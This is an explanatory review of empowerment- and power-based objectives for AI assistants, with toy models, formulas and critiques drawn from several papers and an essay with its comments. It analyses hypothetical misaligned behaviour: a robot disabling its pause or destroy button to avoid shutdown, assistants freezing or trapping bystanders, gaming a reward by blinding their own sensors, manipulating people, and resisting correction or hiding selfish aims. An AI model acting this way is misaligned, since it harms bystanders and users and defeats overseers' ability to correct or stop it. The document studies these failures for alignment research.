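Here γ is the robot's own discount factor, η penalises power that is uneven over time, and ρ penalises risk. The axioms determine some parts of this calculation and leave others open:

| Step | What the axioms imply | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | F(E[f(C)]), with f and F increasing | f and F |
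| Across goals | log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ > 1 | The value of ζ |
| Across people | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ > 0 | The value of ξ |
| Across time | One of three forms | Penalising unevenness, and how much |
| Across chance | One of three forms | Penalising risk, and how much |

The robot maximises long-term power softly, so it usually but not always chooses the better action. Its probability of choosing an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to. With β = 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that leads to one more bit of power than another. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximisation because the robot's model may be wrong and their measure almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power.

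### What such a robot would do

In one of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. The person picks the right option with probability e^b/(e^b + k − 1), where k is the number of options and b measures how reliably they choose. The best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1). With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, which give the person 2.40 bits of individual power. Offering 100 options would reduce this to 1.51 bits, but a robot that maximised empowerment would prefer 100 to 19.

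The robot may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants one of two things and gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the process restarts whenever they fail to confirm. With γ = 0.99, their capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once.

In another toy model, the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it would usually disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would leave the pause button working unless it expected too many pauses or its help was too valuable. Their proof seems to understate how much the value of the help matters, because it scores each state by raising the number of bits to a negative power instead of using the exponential in their objective, 2^(−ξηI).

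With the exponential and ξ = η = 1, leaving the pause button on is better than disabling both buttons only if

γp(2^d − 1) < 1

where p is the chance of being paused at each step and d is the number of bits that the robot's help adds. If it adds 2 bits, p can be as high as about 1/3. If it adds 10 bits, p has to be below about 1 in 1,000, compared with roughly 1 in 11 in Heitzig and Potham's calculation. A more helpful robot therefore has a much stronger incentive to disable its pause button.

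Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are hypotheses that they did not formally analyze. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals and to usually divide resources equally. They also think it might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory S, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They prove that

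B(s) ≤ I(G; S | s) ≤ I(A → S | s) ≤ E(s)

B, calculated from individual power, is a lower bound on goal revelation. Goal revelation is at most the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory, which is at most the person's closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory.

For the first inequality, suppose there are N possible goals, equally likely from the observer's point of view, and no trajectory satisfies more than one. The observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfies. This guess is right at least a fraction c = 2^I/N of the time, where I is individual power. Fano's inequality converts this success rate into a minimum amount of information:

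B = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

H(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c, and B is zero if c is below 1/N. If there are two goals, ζ is 1, and the agent has a 90% chance of reaching either goal, then B is 0.531 bits.

The second inequality holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. Its two sides are equal if the person's goal and the states so far completely determine each action. The third inequality holds because empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the ways the person could act, and their real behaviour is one of those ways.

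To reliably attain whichever of N such goals they choose, a person therefore needs at least log₂ N bits of empowerment, but they may have that much and still be unable to attain any of the goals.

### Seven lights and four rooms

Suppose a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. The hall also has a board with seven lights that are unrelated to the person's goal. A robot can connect the person's controls to either the doors or the lights.

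If the controls work the lights, at each of the three steps the person can switch one of the seven lights or wait. That gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the controls work the doors, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will connect the lights, and the person won't be able to enter any room. If it connected the doors instead, they could enter whichever room they wanted with certainty. The difference in empowerment grows without limit as lights are added. Measuring empowerment by the final state gives the same ranking, because the person can produce 64 patterns of lights (6 bits) if the lights are connected, but can end in only five places (2.32 bits) if the doors are.

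Effective empowerment gives the right answer here. A person who wants to enter a room keeps trying the doors and ignores the lights, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits when the lights are connected and 2 bits when the doors are connected. But this works only if the person doesn't start playing with the lights.

### Swapped commands

In the second counterexample of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals, and the interface gives them the outcome they want 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. An observer learns one bit about the goal when the interface works and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

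Suppose someone swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps giving the same commands. The person now gets the outcome they didn't want 90% of the time and never gets the one they did. The success rate falls from 90% to zero, and the floor B falls from 0.531 bits to zero. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can reverse it and identify the goal from the trajectory as often as before. Empowerment doesn't change either, as with the switch that always ends in the wrong position.

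Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, describe a similar problem with keyboards. If someone randomly rearranges the keys, each key still types a different character, so the information from keypresses to text is the same, but the keyboard is much harder to use. Their remedy assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface is confusing. If X is the command, S the state before it and S′ the state after it, they maximise

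I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S) = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

The first term on the left is meant to reward interfaces that make it clear which command to give. The second is the person's influence on the next state.

The formula doesn't fully solve the keyboard problem. If the text always shows which key the person pressed, H(X | S, S′) is zero for any layout. The score is then the entropy of the keypresses, which random mistakes could increase.

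The score was still informative, probably because many commands in real interfaces have no clear effect. Reddy and colleagues computed it for 540,000 time steps of recordings in which people typed, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. Its average rank correlation with task success was 0.43. In another study, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction was rotated by an unknown angle, while an algorithm adjusted the angle to raise the score. The algorithm mostly settled on either a normal mouse or a fully inverted one. People can learn to use an inverted mouse, but this result shows that the score doesn't reliably distinguish an interface from its opposite.

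The score also depends on how far ahead influence is measured. In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, an assistant ignored many of the player's commands to prevent a crash. This reduced the player's influence on the next step but increased it later in the game. The score correlated negatively with success when it was based on influence one step ahead, and positively when it was based on influence at the end of the game. Reddy and colleagues used the longer period after seeing these results and acknowledge that choosing the period requires some knowledge of what the person is trying to influence.

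Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that individual power handles the swap without assuming that confused people act more randomly. But it does require an assumption about whether the person knows what their commands do. A robot that models the person as fully informed will predict that they give the opposite command after the swap, and will calculate the same individual power as before. The measure falls to reflect the person's difficulty only if the model includes the person's mistake about what the commands do.

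### How often the measures agree

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme. To see how the measures compare in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

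The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem guarantees. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The same state ranked highest for both empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and for both revelation and the floor in 41.8%, far more than the 2% expected by chance among 50 states. Where the top states differed, the gap in rank tended to be small. The state with the highest revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

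These results show how well the measures agree under favourable conditions. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless lights, and the person knew what each action did, so there were no swapped commands. Agreement fell in simulations with more actions and outcomes, which suggests it could be lower in realistic environments.

The simulation also shows why revelation can be low. An observer would need 2.32 bits to identify one of five goals. On average, 1.69 bits were missing because different actions led to the same outcomes, and another 0.14 because the same action was best for more than one goal. In the second case, the person's power may not have fallen. For example, someone who would take the same bus to the library or the bank can still reach either place, even though boarding the bus reveals little about which one they want.

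For a system that people already use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor on goal revelation, which also works when goals overlap. It requires only p, the rate at which people achieve the goal they pursue, and q, the average fraction of all goals that a trajectory happens to satisfy:

I(G; S | s) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If people succeed 80% of the time and the average trajectory satisfies two goals out of ten, the floor is 1.2 bits. If they never succeed, the floor is still 0.32 bits, because consistent failure also gives information about the goal. The success rate is therefore a better warning sign than the floor. Calculating either one requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for a high value might learn to distort the measurement.

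### Who chooses the goals

Unlike empowerment, individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without collecting data on each individual. But a person's computed power depends on how finely the list divides goals. Suppose the list contains sixteen kinds of tea and one visit to a doctor. A robot that offers every tea but no doctor gives the person 4 bits of individual power, while a robot that offers one tea and the doctor gives only 1 bit.

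Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and consider treating every possible state as a goal. That would remove the arbitrary list, but individual power would then favour the useless lights too. With γ = 1, the person in the hall could attain 64 goals if the robot connected the lights and only five if it connected the doors. Any measure that ranks the doors higher must include some judgement about which differences between states matter to people.

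Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of its own list of goals. For instance, if the robot's training determines how it describes the world, it could raise its score by drawing many fine distinctions among the things it already provides.

The model of human behaviour creates a similar risk. In the earlier example, a menu of 100 options gives a person 1.51 bits when their reliability b is 3. If the robot wrongly estimates b as 6, it will calculate 6.01 bits for the same menu, although the person is no better off. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* warns that a robot might learn convenient but inaccurate models of this kind, and calls for independent attempts to break the approach. Its gridworld test with the key and the locked door couldn't reveal such a failure. The list of goals included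 every open cell, and the simulated person only wanted to reach one of them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could also weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and update these weights as it observes the person. This would reduce the influence of the sixteen teas if the person clearly needed a doctor. But the more the robot relies on the weights, the more it behaves like an assistant that infers goals, and the more harm it can do when it infers the wrong one.

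## Bystanders, commitments and manipulation

An assistant in a home or hospital usually works for one user, with other people nearby. Raising the user's empowerment can lower that of these bystanders. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) demonstrated this in small grid worlds. Its 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measures how often it happens across randomly generated layouts.

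### Bystanders

Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment relative to a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

Here J is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment when that assistant is present. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. A bystander whose options have grown can therefore still count as disempowered if those options would have grown more with the reference assistant.

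In one layout from the first version, the user starts trapped in a corner and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a box out of the user's way and into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could help the user just as much by stepping aside, or pull the box back afterwards, but it has no reason to do either. The two people aren't competing, because each earns a separate reward and both can stand on the goal at once. Assistants disempowered the bystander whether they were trained on an estimate of empowerment, on Du and colleagues' variance measure or on either of two measures of choice from Franzmeyer and colleagues.

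Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of this layout by moving the key and the goal, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant couldn't push the box there. Every version had the same walls, boxes and hallway, so the figure is less striking than it seems.

The revised version uses 5 × 5 grids, with 100 layouts for each condition and a horizon of three steps. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the condition. An assistant that used goal inference, the usual alternative, did so more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts, so harm to bystanders is not specific to empowerment.

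Two details of the design affect how far these rates generalise. The program that generates layouts puts boxes around the user and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path, so the user starts with much to gain and the bystander with much to lose. The main text describes the second assistant as inferring the user's goal, but according to an appendix it is told the goal. If so, wrong guesses about the goal can't explain its effect on bystanders.

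In some conditions, the assistant can freeze the bystander for a few steps. In the first version, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to do this increasingly often during training. A moving bystander can block the user, so freezing them makes the results of the user's moves more predictable.

An assistant that pursues the user's goal probably has an even stronger incentive to freeze the bystander than one that maximizes empowerment. It gains from freezing whenever the bystander might get in the way at any point on the user's route. The bystander affects a three-step measure of empowerment only when close to the user, and at that distance a frozen bystander may be a worse obstacle than one who is about to move on. This explanation is a hypothesis that the experiments don't isolate.

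The theorem in the revised version puts a lower limit on the harm. Suppose the assistant chooses actions that help the user and cost the bystander at least δ bits each, and that it does so more often than the reference assistant by a discounted total of η. If everything else it does differently gives the bystander back at most ε bits, then

D ≥ ηδ − ε

If two extra actions each take 1.5 bits from the bystander and at most 1 bit is given back, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. The theorem does little more than add up these losses and gains, since it assumes that the assistant makes such choices, without predicting when. The grids illustrate the special case of blocking a corridor.

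#### Including the bystander

One remedy is joint empowerment, which rewards the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, the joint version raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. This was better than Yang and colleagues had expected. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that empowered only the user, while the bystander earned more.

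Whether the user's loss of reward is a defect depends on whom the assistant should serve. The revised version suggests that an assistant that gives up some of its user's reward to protect a bystander may be better aligned with society's interests, but leaves the question open. In a layout it shows in detail, both people were still better off with the joint assistant than with one that acted at random.

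A plain sum doesn't protect everyone either, because it ranks 5 bits for the user and none for the bystander above 2 bits for each. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate with ξ = 1 doesn't rank them that way. The joint assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows.

Restricting the assistant's abilities was a poor substitute. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and disempowered the bystander about as much as before.

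*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also raises the question of whom to empower, because its method can serve a single chosen person. Reversing the sign of the reward would make the assistant minimise that person's empowerment instead, and Myers and colleagues mention political opponents as a possible target.

#### Gradual disempowerment

Yang and colleagues connect their results to the concern, raised by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, these institutions come to depend less on human participation, and people lose the leverage that has kept the institutions serving them.

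The grid worlds support this only indirectly. They show one person losing options to another person's assistant within 50 steps, with no institutions and no accumulation over time. But a calculation shows how small losses could add up. Suppose ten people each have an assistant that gives its user 1 bit of empowerment and takes 0.2 bits from each of the other nine. Everyone gains 1 bit from their own assistant and loses 1.8 bits to the others, so everyone ends up 0.8 bits worse off. Nobody could improve their position by giving up their assistant, because they would lose its 1 bit and still lose 1.8 bits to the others.

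### Commitments

People often want to give up options, as when they finish projects, make promises or settle down. An assistant that maximises their empowerment has a reason to interfere. Myers and colleagues consider this perhaps the main risk of the approach. They give the example of a couple who have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child.

To test the objective on this case, suppose the couple can choose among 16 destinations each year. While they are undecided about a child, having one is a 17th outcome they could bring about, so they have log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits of empowerment. With a young child they can choose among only four destinations, which gives them 2 bits. After ten years they can reach 32 outcomes, some of them possible only as a family, and they have 5 bits from then on.

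With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per year, remaining undecided is worth 41 bits and having a child is worth 30. The assistant would therefore protect the couple's ability to have a child but oppose their having one.

#### Looking further ahead

Giving the assistant a longer horizon changes which life it favours, but it still favours the same life for everyone with the same options. With γ = 0.98, remaining undecided is worth 204 bits and having a child is worth 223, so the assistant would now support the couple's decision to have a child. It would do so because having a child leads to more possible outcomes later, so it would also push a couple who didn't want a child towards having one.

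The same disagreement arose over Du and colleagues' lunar lander, where a copilot with too large an empowerment bonus hovered and kept the pilot from landing. This is the clearest observed case of an assistant obstructing a commitment. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell, took it as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell replied that the game is too short to be informative. He argued that a real lander has limited fuel, so hovering ends in a crash, while a pilot who lands safely may have years of choices ahead.

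That reply works for commitments that eventually give the agent at least as many options as they take away. Some commitments never do, and some are made in order to give up options. The commenter's examples include environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree as a protest. The protest would be much less effective if they could leave whenever someone asked them to.

#### A second mode

The same commenter considers an assistant that normally maximises empowerment but switches to inferring and supporting the person's goal once it detects that they mean to commit themselves. The commenter doubts that this would work well, because detecting a commitment is itself a form of goal inference. The assistant could therefore repeat the mistakes that empowerment was supposed to avoid. It would obstruct the person if it missed a real decision, and it might help them do something irreversible if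 it mistook a passing thought for a decision.

Another commenter, JenniferRM, proposes a simpler remedy, which is that an AI should offer help and wait for permission before it acts. The couple could then settle the matter by saying what they want. But a reward for empowerment doesn't by itself give the assistant a reason to accept an answer that lowers the reward, so the designer would have to add the permission rule separately.

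### Manipulation and measurement

An assistant can also raise a person's measured influence without giving them anything useful. The earlier examples of useless lights and swapped commands showed that a person's influence may have little to do with their goals. In the cases below, the assistant changes what it observes, how the person behaves or which possibilities it counts. These cases are arguments from the formulas, not experimental results.

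#### Observing less

Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant might exploit its reward if it can limit its own observations. Their measure counts only the information a person's action adds to what the present state already provides, so the action can seem more informative if the assistant hides part of that state from itself.

Suppose someone switches on a lamp exactly when the room is dark, which is half the time. An assistant with a light sensor can predict the person's action, so it adds 0 bits of information about whether the lamp will be on. If the assistant covers the sensor, it can no longer predict the action, which now appears to carry 1 bit. This raises the assistant's reward without changing anything for the person.

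#### Making people less predictable

Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of a person's actions, so an assistant that maximises it may score higher when the person acts less consistently. Suppose someone has promised to visit a friend every Friday and always goes. They could stay at home, but their choice never varies, so their effective empowerment over the visit is 0 bits. If the assistant distracted them into missing one visit in ten, their effective empowerment would rise to 0.469 bits.

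An assistant that maximised empowerment itself would gain nothing from this, because the person was always able to stay at home. That protects the promise but creates a different problem.

#### Influence nobody knows about

Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain short sequences of characters. Channel capacity is a maximum over all possible actions, so it treats this money as nearly as accessible as the money in a person's bank account, even though in practice nobody can work out what to type.

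A locked door with a four-digit code shows how this could mislead an assistant. Someone at the keypad can produce two results, an open door or a closed one, so their empowerment is 1 bit whether or not they know the code, and telling them the code would not increase it. If they guess at random, they open the door on average once in 10,000 attempts, and their effective empowerment is about 0.0015 bits.

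Cannell proposes counting only the actions that a person could realistically find and choose, which requires a model of how they think. The assistant would then have a reason to reveal the code. But its reward would depend on the accuracy of that model, and an assistant that overestimated what people know would again have no reason to tell them the code.

Another commenter imagines an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Different actions lead to different universes, so the person has enormous empowerment, but they can't predict what any action will do. The commenter adds that people often prefer to limit their own power. They may want others to have some too, or may not want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

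### Cannell's argument

Cannell nevertheless argues that a safe AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values and could simply empower people. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. According to Cannell, at least one of these statements must be true:

1. Agents with different goals don't converge on seeking empowerment in realistic environments.
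2. An approximate drive for empowerment isn't useful for AGI.
3. AGI won't learn models of itself and of others.
4. An altruistic AGI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell rejects the first because of the evidence for instrumental convergence, and adds that if it were true, AI would be less dangerous anyway. Rejecting the first mostly rules out the second, since an approximation to something useful for nearly every goal should itself be useful. The third is implausible because an AGI needs a model of the world, and the world includes the AGI and other agents, so only the fourth remains.

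If this is true, research on selfish and altruistic AGI would largely be the same research. Both systems would predict possible futures, find an agent in them and estimate that agent's empowerment, with the selfish system looking for itself and the altruistic one for people. Most technical objections to the altruistic system would then apply to the selfish one too.

One commenter asks why all four statements couldn't be false. Nothing in the argument rules this out. An AGI could seek power, benefit from a drive for empowerment and model other people, but making it care about them might still be much harder than making it care about itself. Cannell accepts in the comments that identifying the right agents, and following them as they change, is a large part of the challenge.

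Another commenter illustrates the difficulty with an AI that learns to feel bad when it notices a helpless person. It could remove the feeling by helping the person, but also by not thinking about them or no longer counting them as a person. Cannell replies that empowerment would be the AGI's basic objective from the start, not one learned from such feelings. That answers the objection about learned motives, but the designers would still need a way to specify which parts of the AGI's model are people.

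#### From empowerment to good outcomes

The argument also needs a premise about values, because an AGI that empowered people might not give them good lives. Cannell expects that it would, because plans for different long-term goals become more alike as agents look further ahead. As the discount factor approaches 1, the best plan for increasing a person's empowerment should become nearly the same as the best plan for achieving whatever they value.

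The theorems on power-seeking don't support a claim this strong. Tarsney proves that no single ranking of positions fits every goal. The proof doesn't depend on impatience, so the right ranking would still depend on the goal even if the agent looked further ahead.

Charlie Steiner objects that an AI that wants a person to be powerful will oppose their using that power, because using it often means giving some up. Suppose someone's savings double every year and each coin gives them one more option, so that their empowerment is the logarithm of their savings. Spending half of the savings now lowers their empowerment by 1 bit in that year and every year after. The discounted total is 10 bits with γ = 0.9 and 100 bits with γ = 0.99, so an AI that looks further ahead opposes the purchase more strongly.

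Cannell agrees that empowerment always favours saving, and says this is why the title contains the word "almost". The proposed remedy is to learn people's short-term values directly, which Cannell expects to be easier than learning their long-term ones, and to use empowerment for the rest. Cannell also argues that much apparent spending only converts one kind of empowerment into another, as when someone pays for an outing with friends and gains closer relationships.

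The commenter who raised the lander example points out that the boundary between short and long term is hard to set. The AI pursues empowerment over too short a period if the boundary is too close, and never lets people use up their empowerment if it is too far away. A designer could tell the AI to maximise people's empowerment on a certain date and to be indifferent to what they do with it afterwards. People could then use it freely after that date, but until then the AI would still have a reason to discourage commitments and to influence what people want.

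#### Changing the person

Steiner also worries that an AI could make people more powerful by changing them until they wanted power for its own sake. People with very different values would then all want the same thing. Another commenter imagines an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday or brainwashing the person into acquiring resources more effectively from Tuesday onwards. Both raise the person's later empowerment, and it isn't clear how the formula would distinguish between them.

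Cannell has three replies:

- **Efficiency:** an AI with superhuman abilities could produce wealth more easily than it could turn a person into someone who produces it.
- **Identity:** the AI has to empower the same person over time, so it can't change them beyond recognition.
- **Interests:** changes that increase someone's power are likely to be in their long-term interest, whatever their values are.

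The first reply depends on circumstances, and Cannell elsewhere describes influencing people with "some clever words" as fairly easy for an AI. Steiner answers the second by saying that identity would only constrain the AI's search, so the AI could still alter everything that its test of identity left out. The third relies on the convergence that the critics dispute. Cannell expects that maximising empowerment might remove a minority of human values, mainly those concerning sex and reproduction. A commenter objects that people value fun and the absence of suffering for their own sake, and that values like these determine whether the future is worth having.

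#### A refusal to let go

In the comments, JenniferRM raises the hard case of someone who decides to die after 500 full years of life. Death reduces empowerment to zero, so an AI that maximised this person's empowerment would try to prevent it. Cannell considers this the right result, arguing that most people who want to die would prefer an end to their suffering if they could have one. Another commenter notes that euthanasia is legal in several countries and may sometimes be the moral choice.

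JenniferRM's objection applies to anything people want that reduces their empowerment, even slightly, and not only to death. If they have to overpower or bargain with the AI to get it, they still need the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Cannell thinks corrigibility would be unnecessary if empowerment were the right objective, because an AI built to empower people would also give them power over itself. But the couple's assistant protected their option to have a child while opposing their use of it, and an AI could also oppose people's attempts to overrule it while protecting their option to do so.

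People would also have trouble telling whether they had built the altruistic version. Cannell acknowledges that altruistic and selfish AGIs would both start by gathering power for themselves, since an AI needs power to help others too, and that an AGI's words and actions might not reveal which kind it was. Cannell suggests testing the AI in closed simulations and examining its internal workings. Without such tests, people might have to wait until a selfish AI stopped sharing its power, when it might already be too strong to correct.
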